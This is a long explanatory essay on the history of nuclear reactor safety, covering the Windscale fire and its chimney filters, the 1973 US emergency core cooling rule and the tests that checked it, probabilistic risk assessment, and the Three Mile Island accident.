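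The committee concluded that the main cause was the second heating, "too soon and too rapidly applied". It thought it most likely that this heating split the aluminium around one or more uranium cartridges. The exposed uranium would then have reacted with the air and given off heat, and later releases of stored energy would have added more heat until the metal caught fire. The committee could not rule out that the fire began in a cartridge of lithium and magnesium, which Windscale was irradiating to make tritium. In that case, the second heating would have released pockets of stored energy while the core was already hot.

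The summary attributed the fire partly to poor instruments and partly to faults of judgement by the staff. The historian Lorna Arnold, who went through the papers three decades later, concluded that the precise cause was still unclear. She also thought the accident had become inevitable and that the government had been too quick to blame the men on duty.

More than 40 hours passed between the start of the second heating and the first clear sign of radioactivity in the chimney. That delay is consistent with heat building up slowly in a few cartridges, but it does not establish which metal burned first. The difference hardly mattered to the operators, because either fire would have begun in a region their thermocouples did not cover, and they had no good way to tell a fire from an anneal. It would have mattered more to anyone planning another anneal. If the lithium-magnesium cartridges were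 to blame, removing them first might have been enough to prevent another fire, whereas a fire that began in the uranium could have started in almost any channel.

Dismantling the pile may eventually help to settle the question, but the energy stored in the graphite complicates the work. Minshall and Wickham report that samples from both cores still hold substantial amounts, so even in Pile 1 neither the anneals nor the fire can have heated all the graphite enough to clear it. The plan is to pack the graphite in grout, which warms up as it sets. Minshall and Wickham calculate that this slow, mild heating would release only a small part of the energy. The operators shut down Pile 2 after the fire and never annealed it again. Hansard records that a minister told Parliament there were no credible circumstances in which it could accidentally become hot enough to release the stored energy.

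### Why the chimneys had filters

In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research establishment, worked out what would happen if a pile caught fire and its cooling air carried the radioactivity away. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he raised this with Leonard Owen, who chaired the committee designing the piles. Owen told him not to be silly, and said of the air going up the chimney, "Can't filter that." Price then went to John Dunworth, who was in charge of Harwell's reactors, and through him to the director, John Cockcroft. Cockcroft then visited the United States and came back convinced that the piles needed filters.

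The University of Manchester's *Sir John Cockcroft* also credits Price's warnings. In another common account, Cockcroft acted because he heard on his American visit that radioactive particles had been found in the countryside around the Oak Ridge pile. He assumed they came from its chimney, but they had apparently come from the chemical plant next door. If this account is right, he was worried about a small, steady leak of dust in ordinary operation. Both accounts could be true, since Price could have alarmed him and the news from Oak Ridge could have made up his mind.

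By then the chimneys were already well under construction, and the builders could no longer put the filters at the bottom. They put them at the top instead, in the square bulges that made Windscale's skyline famous. The office of Christopher Hinton, who was responsible for building the plant, called the filters "Cockcroft's follies".

The filters would stop particles of a given size whether they came from a leaking cartridge, a fire or a fault that nobody had thought of. They were much less effective against vapours.

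### How much the filters caught

Many popular accounts say the filters prevented a catastrophe. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* says they trapped roughly 90 per cent of the escaping radioactive material, without giving a source. World Nuclear News' *UKAEA works on Windscale* says only that they caught most of it. Another estimate is that they caught half of the strontium and caesium that travelled as particles, and none of the iodine vapour.

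The best estimates of the release cannot decide between these figures. The reactor's few instruments recorded little of use, so Garland and Wakeford worked from contamination found downwind, which shows how much got past the filters but not how much they stopped. Three substances dominated: iodine-131, caesium-137 and polonium-210. Garland and Wakeford think their totals for these are right to within a factor of about two. Because the plume seems to have spread further east than earlier studies had allowed, their totals are also higher. For iodine-131 they estimate 1,800 terabecquerels, compared with the older figure of about 740. (A terabecquerel is a million million radioactive decays per second.)

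For iodine, though, a bounding calculation can test the 90 per cent claim. If the filters had stopped nine-tenths of the iodine and 1,800 terabecquerels still escaped, 18,000 would have gone up the chimney, which is more than the burning fuel contained. At 180 megawatts the pile had about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ fissions per second, of which nearly 3 per cent led to iodine-131. After some weeks of steady running, iodine-131 decays as fast as it forms, so the whole core held about 160,000 terabecquerels. The 120 burning channels were about 3.5 per cent of the 3,440 in the pile, so they held about 5,700 terabecquerels. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, and the reactor had been shut down for about four, apart from the brief heatings. After that decay, roughly 4,000 terabecquerels remained, or perhaps 8,000 if the burning channels had been running at twice the average power.

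So the filters cannot have caught close to 90 per cent of the iodine. The likely reason is its chemical form. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of how iodine behaves in accidents, says the burning uranium gave off volatile iodine, mostly as the element and possibly in organic compounds. A filter made for dust lets most of this vapour through, although it may catch iodine that has stuck to smoke particles.

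This calculation does not apply to strontium, plutonium or fragments of burnt fuel, which travel mainly as particles. The filters probably held back a good deal of these, and without them the land nearby would have been more heavily contaminated. In this respect, the filters can reasonably be called a success, though critics had thought them useless. But the main danger to the public came from iodine, and the filters were much less effective against it.

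### The milk ban

People downwind depended largely on a different safeguard, a ban on local milk. Iodine-131 falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer, especially in people exposed as children. Within days the authorities stopped deliveries from 17 farms, and they soon extended the ban to a coastal strip reaching about 20 kilometres south-east of the works. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ban lasted about six weeks there and that some three million litres of milk were poured away.

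The authorities had set the limit for iodine in milk so that no child's thyroid would receive more than 200 milligray (a unit of absorbed radiation). Most of the doses measured in 29 local children were a few tens of milligray, and the highest was 160. Some children evidently drank contaminated milk despite the ban, and one estimate for children who were not measured goes up to 360 milligray. According to an earlier study cited by McNally and colleagues, a fully effective ban would have halved the total thyroid dose in the part of Cumbria within 50 kilometres of the works.

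McNally and colleagues followed children born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958 and counted thyroid cancers from 1981 to 2020. Earlier calculations had implied about eight extra cases in the affected parts of the county. They found five cases among 4,709 children from the two more contaminated areas, a rate about a third lower than in the rest of Cumbria. None were in the worst-affected area, but only 643 of the children were born there, so the study could not rule out a rate there up to three times that of the rest of the county.

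## Emergency core cooling and deliberately pessimistic rules

Unlike the Windscale piles, the first American power reactors stood inside containment buildings, sealed shells strong enough to hold the steam that would escape if a large pipe broke. In the 1960s reactors grew too big for regulators to rely on the building alone, and public safety came to depend on tanks and pumps that would flood the core with water in an emergency. Nobody was willing to test these systems by breaking a main pipe in a working plant, so the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed reactors, made designers calculate the accident with assumptions chosen to make it look worse than anyone expected.

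### When containment was no longer enough

The early commercial plants produced around 200 megawatts of electricity, but by 1967 utilities were ordering plants of more than 1,000. A reactor of that size generates about 3,000 megawatts of heat. By the rules of thumb given earlier, its decay heat is about 200 megawatts at shutdown and falls to about 60 within the first hour. The core holds roughly 100 tonnes of uranium dioxide, and each kilogram needs about 1.3 million joules to go from operating temperature to fully molten. With no water to carry the heat away, 60 megawatts would melt the core in

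(100,000 kg × 1.3 × 10⁶ J/kg) / (60 × 10⁶ J/s) ≈ 2,200 seconds

or a little over half an hour.

A small core could melt about as quickly as a large one, but it would be easier to contain. Molten fuel produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface, and a mass 15 times as large has only about six times the surface area. Engineers could hope that the molten core of a small reactor would solidify before it escaped. A large core might melt through the steel vessel and the concrete beneath, or produce enough steam and gas to burst the building. In 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge concluded that nobody could be sure containment would survive a meltdown, and recommended better emergency cooling.

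In a large plant, the containment could now fail if the cooling failed, so the two were no longer independent layers of protection. Emergency cooling was also replacing some of the protection that distance had provided. Utilities had to buy the land around a reactor to keep the public out, and according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, they pressed manufacturers for engineered safeguards that would let them buy less of it.

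In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, water enters the vessel through several inlet pipes. It flows down the *downcomer*, a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core, and then up through the fuel. If an inlet pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and most of the water leaves within about half a minute, much of it as steam. Engineers call this stage *blowdown*. Tanks of water under gas pressure then empty into the other inlet pipes, and pumps take over when the tanks run out. To cool the fuel, the new water has to flow down the downcomer, fill the bottom of the vessel and rise through the core.

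### The semiscale tests

Computer programs predicted that it would. To check them, engineers at the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho built an apparatus called Semiscale, which used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Its heated core was nine inches tall, about one-sixteenth the height of the fuel in a commercial plant.

In the 1970 and 1971 tests, engineers opened a simulated break, let the water escape, and injected emergency coolant. Steam rising through the downcomer to the break held back the coolant coming down. To the investigators' surprise, about 90 per cent of the injected water left through the break without reaching the core. Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests* adds that in certain cases steam kept all of it out of the core, and that the assumed safety margins were revised downward.

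Reactor manufacturers and AEC officials objected that Semiscale was not a model of any real plant. It had only one cooling loop, so steam had fewer ways out than in a plant with two to four loops. Its narrow passages also exposed the water to a lot of hot metal, so more of the water would boil. The Idaho engineers had built the apparatus to test computer programs. Olson (1972), reporting on three of the later tests, describes the data as a basis for measuring the "maturity" of such programs.

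But this defence did not help the manufacturers much, because they had used similar programs to show that their plants were safe. The tests could not show that emergency cooling would fail in a full-size reactor, but the programs' predictions had been wrong for a fairly simple apparatus, and nobody had results from a full-scale experiment to use instead.

### The hearings

On 29 June 1971 the AEC published interim criteria for emergency cooling, which took effect at once. A court decision reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter (1975) records that the commission cited design changes in the industry and its own semiscale tests. On 30 November it opened a formal rulemaking.

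The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was already under attack on other subjects. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at its Livermore laboratory, had been warning since 1969 that routine releases from reactors would cause cancer. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) notes that the AEC retreated in 1971 and proposed stricter limits on these releases. The emergency cooling hearings, which began on 27 January 1972, gave the AEC's critics another chance to challenge it. The sessions ran intermittently until July 1973 and took up about six months in all.

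The physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford led much of the questioning for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group. Some of the most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own experts, including semiscale researchers who travelled from Idaho. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge, had told the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with a full-scale experiment.

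AEC regulatory staff submitted a proposed rule in April 1973, and the commission adopted a version of it that December. The rule has two parts. Section 50.46 of the federal regulations sets limits that the calculated accident must not exceed, and Appendix K prescribes how to do the calculation.

### What the rule limited

Most of the limits concern the cladding, the zirconium-alloy tube around the fuel pellets. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat:

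Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂ + heat

The oxygen also makes the metal brittle, so an overheated rod may shatter when cold water finally reaches it.

The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), which is 100 °F below the interim limit. Oxidation may not penetrate more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The NRC, which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, explains that these two limits are meant to keep the cladding ductile after quenching. To guard against an explosion, total hydrogen may not exceed 1 per cent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires it.

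The temperature limit matters so much because the reaction speeds up steeply with heat. Appendix K uses the Baker–Just equation, which gives the amount of zirconium consumed, *w*, in milligrams per square centimetre after *t* seconds:

*w*² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × *t* × e^(−45,500/*RT*)

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *R* is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per degree. For cladding 0.6 millimetres thick that oxidises from the outside only, the equation gives these times to reach 17 per cent:

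| Cladding temperature | Time to 17 per cent oxidation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 °C | 2.4 hours |
| 1,204 °C (the limit) | 12 minutes |
| 1,400 °C | 2 minutes |

Beyond some temperature above the limit, the reaction heats the cladding faster than steam can cool it, and the temperature rises uncontrollably.

### What the rule made designers assume

Appendix K has about 40 required and acceptable features, by the NRC's count. The table lists some of the main pessimistic ones.

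| Required assumption | Doubt that it covered |
|---|---|
| The reactor has been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power | Errors in measuring power |
| Fission products give off 20 per cent more decay heat than in a 1971 draft standard | Limited data on decay heat |
| Cladding oxidises at the Baker–Just rate and never runs short of steam | Uncertain reaction rates |
| All water injected while steam is blocking the downcomer is lost | The semiscale result |
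| Once a spot on a fuel rod has dried out, efficient boiling does not resume there during blowdown | Whether water could wet such hot metal again |
| If water rises through the core by less than an inch a second, only steam cools the dry fuel above it | How much help droplets would give |
| The most damaging single failure disables part of the emergency cooling | Breakdowns of valves, pumps or power supplies |

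These pessimistic assumptions compound, and the first two together make the assumed decay heat 1.22 times the expected value (1.02 × 1.2). In effect, the AEC required a bounding calculation, but only for the uncertainties it had listed. The rule about lost water is the clearest example of a surprise leading to a requirement. Nobody yet knew how much water would get past the steam in a real plant, so the rule assumed that none would until the steam flow had died down.

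Nobody ever proved that the assumptions together were pessimistic enough. In 2009 Mark Leyse, a member of the public, petitioned the NRC to tighten the rule, alleging that several parts, including the 2,200 °F limit, were not conservative. NRC staff examined his case at length in *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*.

### What LOFT measured

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor designed to undergo this accident, was already under construction in Idaho when the hearings began. Its completion date slipped from 1971 to 1973 and beyond, partly because of a dispute within the AEC. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, had stopped work to impose stricter quality control. According to Idaho National Laboratory, he sided with those who thought reliable back-up systems could prevent accidents and who saw little point in studying the moment-by-moment course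 of an accident that would never happen. As a result, the AEC wrote its rule about five years before it had a nuclear test to compare the rule with.

The first such test, L2-2, took place in December 1978 at half power. Time magazine reported around then that critics were still pointing out that nobody had ever really tested a core cooling system. The forecast was that the cladding would reach 1,350 °F (about 730 °C) and that cooling water would return within 90 seconds. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the cladding reached about 1,000 °F (540 °C) and the water returned in 44 seconds. In L2-3, run at higher power on 12 May 1979, the cladding peaked at about 640 °C, and the calculated temperatures were again too high, by around 100 degrees over most of the core.

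*Preliminary posttest analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiment L2-2* reports that water rewetted the fuel across the whole core during blowdown. The forecasts had not included this rewetting, which happened between six and eight seconds after the break, long before the emergency supply could have refilled the vessel. It removed about 40 per cent of the heat stored in the fuel. Appendix K required designers to ignore this kind of cooling.

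The surprise was welcome, but it was still a failure of prediction, and there were two reasons not to count on the result. First, the researchers had fixed thermometers to the outside of the rods, where they might have acted as small cooling fins, although separate tests later suggested that this made little difference. Second, and more seriously, the main coolant pumps kept turning after the break in both experiments, which helped push water back into the core. In a later test, L2-5, operators switched the pumps off within a second, as a power cut might. The cladding then reached 1,078 kelvin (about 805 °C), which was close to the calculated value but still some 400 degrees below the legal limit. The pessimistic rule therefore left an ample margin for an accident of this kind, at this scale.

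### Why a small model cannot be right in every way

LOFT's designers scaled most of its volumes and flow areas by the ratio of its power to that of a typical plant, 50 megawatts to 3,000, or 1 to 60, according to a set of experiment summaries, *LOFT/L3-, Loss of Fluid Test, 7. NRC L3 Small Break LOCA Experiment*. A vessel can be made 60 times smaller in different ways, but all of them distort something.

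If designers build a model at the plant's full height but with one-sixtieth of its volume, water takes the same time to fall as it would in the plant. But the model is narrower by a factor of 7.7, the square root of 60, so each litre of water touches 7.7 times as much wall. Hot walls that would matter little in the plant may therefore boil off a large part of the water in the model.

If the designers shrink every dimension equally, each one falls by a factor of 3.9, the cube root of 60. The wall area is then only 3.9 times too large for the volume of water, but the column of water that pushes coolant into the core is about a quarter of its full height, and water falls through it in half the time. The designers must therefore accept either a larger excess of wall area or a column that is too short.

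Size mattered even more for the water lost in the semiscale tests, because researchers did not know which scaling law to apply. Under one law, the steam speed needed to hold back all the water increases with the square root of the vessel's size. Under the other, which assumes that surface tension sets the size of the waves and drops, the speed is the same in a vessel of any size. From a model at one-fifteenth scale, the two predictions for a full-size plant differ by a factor of √15, or nearly four. Rothe, Crowley and Block (1978), in *Progress on ECC Bypass Scaling*, reconciled nearly all the existing data from small vessels, but conceded that methods for extrapolating to full scale "remain equivocal".

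In the 1980s the United States, Germany and Japan settled much of this by building larger test facilities. The Upper Plenum Test Facility at Mannheim, in Germany, had a full-size copy of the vessel and main pipes of a 1,300-megawatt plant. It had no fuel, so machinery supplied the steam and water that a hot core would have produced. In *Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*, Beckjord sent the NRC's licensing office these results and those of the Cylindrical Core Test Facility, a Japanese apparatus with about 2,000 electrically heated rods.

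| Facility | Source of heat or steam | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Semiscale, 1970–71 | electric heaters | core 1/16 of full height |
| Vessel model used by Rothe and colleagues | steam supply | 1/15 in length |
| LOFT | nuclear fuel | 1/60 in power and most volumes |
| Cylindrical Core Test Facility | electric heaters | 1/21 in volume, full height |
| Upper Plenum Test Facility | steam and water supply | full size |

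At full size, steam rose mainly on the side of the downcomer near the broken pipe, while water from the other inlets poured down the far side. More water therefore reached the bottom of the vessel than the NRC's formula, which came from small models, had predicted. The two streams have little room to separate in a narrow model, so tests at one-fifteenth scale were unlikely to show this clearly, however many were run.

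The rule that all the injected water was lost had thus taken the place of a measurement for about fifteen years, and it had erred on the safe side. No large pipe of this kind has ever broken in a commercial plant, so the emergency cooling systems have never been used in the accident they were designed for.

Most plants will never have a full-scale test facility like the one at Mannheim. Designers of newer reactors still test small models, check a computer program against the results, and then use the program to extrapolate to full size, as *Scaling up assessment of natural circulation phenomena in integral Small Modular Reactor* recommends. This is reasonable, but it relies on the program already including any effect that appears only at full size.

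### Best estimates and the list of phenomena

Citing the considerable research done since the original rule, the NRC offered owners an alternative in 1988. An amendment effective that October (NRC, 1988) allowed them to calculate the accident as realistically as they could, provided they also estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. In its guidance, the agency accepted 95 per cent as a high probability. Owners could also keep using Appendix K.

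A realistic calculation of this accident involves too many processes to study them all closely, so the NRC's researchers developed a *phenomena identification and ranking table*. A panel of experts divides the accident into stages, lists what could happen in each part of the plant, and ranks every item by its effect on a chosen result, usually the cladding temperature. Heat stored in the fuel ranks high during blowdown, for example, while decay heat matters more later. Analysts then concentrate on the uncertainty in the highest-ranked items.

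A common way to combine the uncertainties is to run the program many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range. Analysts want a temperature that they can be 95 per cent confident is higher than 95 per cent of all possible results. Any one run has a 0.95 chance of falling below that 95 per cent mark. The chance that 59 independent runs all fall below it is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so the hottest of 59 runs is above the mark with just over 95 per cent confidence. Conveniently, the number of runs stays the same whether there are five uncertain inputs or fifty. But the 95 per cent refers only to the inputs that the analysts varied and the equations in the program. If the panel left out a phenomenon, all 59 runs leave it out too, and the stated confidence does not change.

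The main argument for the older, pessimistic method is that its assumptions leave a margin that can absorb an effect nobody listed, as the extra fuel tubes did at Hanford. Best estimates tend to reveal this margin, and owners then have good commercial reasons to use it. In 2000, for instance, the NRC's executive director asked the commissioners to relax the 2 per cent allowance on reactor power for plants with better instruments. Travers (2000), in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models"*, expected this to permit "small but cost-beneficial" increases in power. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, 2 per cent is 60 megawatts of heat. The allowance was meant to cover measurement error, so the change was logical, but it also reduced any incidental protection against other errors.

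Pessimistic rules can mislead engineers about their own plant. A designer who must assume that dry fuel stays dry has no reason to find out what keeps the pumps turning, although LOFT tests showed that the pumps made a large difference. The rules also concentrated effort on the sudden break of the largest pipe, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a valve that stuck open. To get water into the core in time after a large break, plants needed emergency diesel generators that could start from cold in about ten seconds, and repeated tests of such fast starts wore the engines.

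Where large tests have been done, best estimates are better than deliberately pessimistic rules because they show which effects deserve attention. Without such tests, a precise statement of uncertainty is hard to defend, so the crude allowance of 1973 was probably the right choice for its time. But a margin in the calculated temperature helps only if the overlooked phenomenon raises the temperature, and the next omission to become important did not.

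### Fuel that crumbles

The 1973 rule dealt mainly with damage to the cladding, the tube that holds the fuel pellets. The calculations allowed for the cladding to swell, burst or turn brittle, but generally assumed that the pellets stayed stacked in place. This was a fair approximation for fuel that had spent only a short time in a reactor.

Engineers measure *burnup*, the energy that fuel has produced, in gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium. As burnup increases, fission gas collects in tiny bubbles within the pellet. If the pellet then heats up quickly while the pressure around it falls, the bubbles can break it into fragments as fine as sand. Meanwhile the cladding swells. The fragments slide down into the swollen part and make it hotter, and if the cladding bursts, some escape into the coolant. The NRC calls these three steps fragmentation, relocation and dispersal.

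There had been some warning of all this. In German tests in the early 1980s, broken pellets had slumped into swollen cladding at fairly low burnup. In 2006, researchers at the Halden reactor in Norway tested a rod at about 92 gigawatt-days per tonne, far above the usual limits, and much of its fuel moved or escaped. In tests for the NRC at Studsvik, in Sweden, around 2011, burst rods also expelled fine fragments. In 2021 NRC researchers put the onset of fine fragmentation at about 55 gigawatt-days per tonne, when American plants could already take a rod to an average of 62.

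Escaped fuel could block the flow of water, collect where nobody planned to cool it, or add to the radioactivity outside the core. A low cladding temperature makes a burst less likely, so the old limits give some indirect protection. But they do not cap the amount of fuel that may leave the rods, and rods can burst well below 2,200 °F.

Researchers had meanwhile found gaps in the limits themselves. In its 2014 proposal, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, the NRC cited newly identified ways in which cladding becomes brittle. For example, cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal operation, so an old tube may turn brittle well before it reaches 17 per cent oxidation. In 2022 the agency opened for comment a petition to abolish both the temperature and the oxidation limits. Both were still in force in 2025, according to an NRC notice from that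 year.

The question has become more pressing because plant owners want to run fuel for longer, using uranium enriched beyond the usual 5 per cent. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed requirements for such fuel that would address its fragmentation, relocation and dispersal. They are part of a far larger revision of reactor licensing, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. According to POWER magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the revision would remove "unnecessary conservatism". He hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

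The proposal includes a new section, 50.46a, that would treat breaks above a certain size as beyond the design basis. Owners could analyse those breaks with best estimates instead of the traditional pessimistic assumptions. Fewer rods would probably burst in the calculations, which would reduce the calculated dispersal of fuel. The treatment of crumbling fuel would therefore depend heavily on how realistic the computer programs are. The agency had drafted a similar rule by 2010 but never adopted it.

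The NRC puts the frequency of such large breaks at around one in 100,000 per reactor per year. It would limit the total increase in core damage frequency from an owner's changes under the new section to about one in a million per reactor per year. An owner therefore could not give up all protection against large breaks, because if every such break led to core damage, the increase would be about ten times the limit. But this safeguard depends on the estimated frequency of large breaks, which rests partly on expert judgement because no such break has happened.

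The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the NRC independent advice, supported the wider proposal in July 2026. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee welcomed justified cuts in excessive conservatism but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities. It also warned that the speed and breadth of the changes might produce gaps and contradictions.

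The text of 50.46a makes some allowance for an incomplete list. The agency could restrict a reactor's operation if its emergency cooling analysis no longer met the requirements. The reasons given in the text include the discovery of "phenomena unknown at the time of approval".

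## The Reactor Safety Study, Three Mile Island and incomplete lists of accidents

The 1973 emergency cooling rule dealt with one kind of accident, a broken coolant pipe. While the AEC was writing it, another team was trying to estimate how often the core of an American reactor would melt from any cause. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took about 60 people three years. Their report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of commercial reactors.

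In March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Reactor Safety Study had listed the mechanical failures involved, but not how the operators would respond to them.

Before the study, the AEC had estimated the harm a severe accident could do but had little idea how likely one was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

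### Event trees and fault trees

A PRA replaces that kind of guess with a calculation. Analysts start from an event that disturbs the plant and draw an *event tree*, which branches each time a safety system works or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small pipe leaks once in 100 reactor-years. Emergency injection should then replace the lost water. If it fails, the core melts, and the containment building holds nine times out of ten.

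| Injection | Containment | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | 0.01 | core intact |
| fails | holds | 0.01 × 0.0004 × 0.9 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | core melts, little escapes |
| fails | fails | 0.01 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ | core melts, large release |

The 0.0004 comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In this plant, two pump lines can each supply enough water. A line fails if its pump does not start (probability 0.01), its valve stays shut (0.005) or its power is off (0.005). These probabilities add up to about 0.02. Injection fails only if both lines fail, so the analyst multiplies 0.02 by 0.02.

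That multiplication is correct only if the lines fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a maintenance crew sometimes tests both lines on the same day and mistakenly leaves both valves shut, disabling injection once in 1,000 demands. The probability that injection fails rises from 0.0004 to 0.0014, and the frequency of core melt rises from one in 250,000 reactor-years to about one in 71,000. A third line would make failure fifty times less likely if the lines were independent, but if the crew can leave all three valves shut, it only lowers the probability from 0.0014 to about 0.001.

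Analysts call this a *common-cause failure*. They rarely have enough data to estimate each cause separately, so they often assume that a fixed share of a component's failures, perhaps 5 per cent, also disables its twin. In the example, 5 per cent of 0.02 gives the same 0.001. If the share comes from maintenance records, it includes unidentified causes that have already disabled equipment somewhere. This is one of the few places where a PRA partly allows for items missing from its list.

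Designers still use these methods. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, written for the British version of a modern French reactor, uses fault trees in the same way and reports the result as a core damage frequency per reactor per year.

### The 1975 estimate and the Lewis review

Rasmussen's team divided the events that could lead to a core melt into losses of coolant and *transients*, which are other disturbances that require the reactor to shut down. They estimated the chance of a complete meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. For the 100 plants expected by about 1980, that meant one meltdown every 200 years. The study's summary gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as a factor of five either way.

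There was too little operating experience to test this estimate. The NRC pointed out that commercial reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. But even if the true frequency had been 1 in 200 per reactor-year, a hundred times the estimate, the chance of no fuel melting in that time would have been e⁻¹, or 37 per cent.

The summary nevertheless compared reactors with other hazards very confidently. It claimed that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people, and plotted the risk from 100 reactors on the same chart as the risk from meteorites. The comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers. A history by the NRC says that some AEC officials had wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and that the team presented its low probabilities more confidently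 than the limited data justified.

In 1977, after strong criticism, the NRC asked an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and urged the agency to use it more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the report was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it. According to an NRC summary of the review, Rasmussen's staff had also ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms.

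Lewis and his colleagues found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. The study did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It dealt inadequately with common causes of failure, although the NRC had published an appendix on them. The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

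One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was more sceptical than the rest and doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melt was much rarer than experience had already shown it to be. His objection did not make the method useless, because a PRA can rank a plant's weak points even if its overall risk estimate is unreliable, but the public debate had been about the overall estimate.

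In January 1979 the NRC disowned the summary. The campaign group WISE International quotes the NRC as saying that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The nuclear industry was more favourable to the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which largely supports Lewis's main criticism. The 1981 journal article *WASH-1400*, named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

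### The morning of 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was running at nearly full power when its main feedwater pumps stopped at about 4 a.m. These pumps supplied the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. That water warmed up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some out.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Control rods drop and end the chain reaction |
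| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close, but sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically |
| 4½ minutes | Operators sharply reduce the injection |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds both emergency feedwater lines shut and opens them |
| 73 and 100 minutes | Operators stop the main coolant pumps, two at a time |
| 2 hours 20 minutes | Someone closes a backup valve, which stops the leak |
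| 3 hours 20 minutes | Emergency injection restarts and begins to cover the core again |
| about 10 hours | Hydrogen burns inside the containment |
| about 16 hours | A coolant pump runs again and steady cooling returns |

The operators cut the injection because a gauge showed the water level rising in the *pressuriser*, a tank that normally holds steam above water and keeps the whole system under pressure. Its level normally shows how full the system is. But the relief valve on top of the pressuriser was stuck open, so water and steam flowed up through the tank, while bubbles forming elsewhere pushed more water into it. The level therefore rose as the reactor lost coolant.

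The operators' training had stressed that they must never let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. It had a light for the relief valve, but the light went out when the valve received an electrical signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. When the light went out, the operators reasonably took the valve to be shut.

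The operators stopped the coolant pumps because they were shaking as they drew in a mixture of water and steam. The moving mixture had kept the fuel fairly cool. Once it stopped, the steam and water separated and left the top of the core dry. Nearly half of the zirconium in the core, far more than the 1 per cent limit in the 1973 rule, then reacted with steam and gave off hydrogen.

Some of the hydrogen escaped into the containment and burned, raising the pressure to about half of what the building was designed for. More collected at the top of the reactor vessel, and for several days NRC staff feared that it would mix with oxygen and explode. They were wrong, because the water contained so much hydrogen that any oxygen produced by radiation would recombine with it. The vessel did not fail, although about 20 tonnes of molten material had run to its bottom. Nobody knew this until engineers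 got cameras into the vessel years later.

### What the study had covered

Rasmussen's list covered the mechanical part of the accident. His team had analysed small leaks, loss of feedwater, relief valves that failed to close and valves that workers left shut after a test. They had concluded that small leaks, transients and human error contributed much of the risk. In September 1978, six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The agency's 1984 draft guide, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, counted this shift of attention from large breaks to small ones among the study's important insights.

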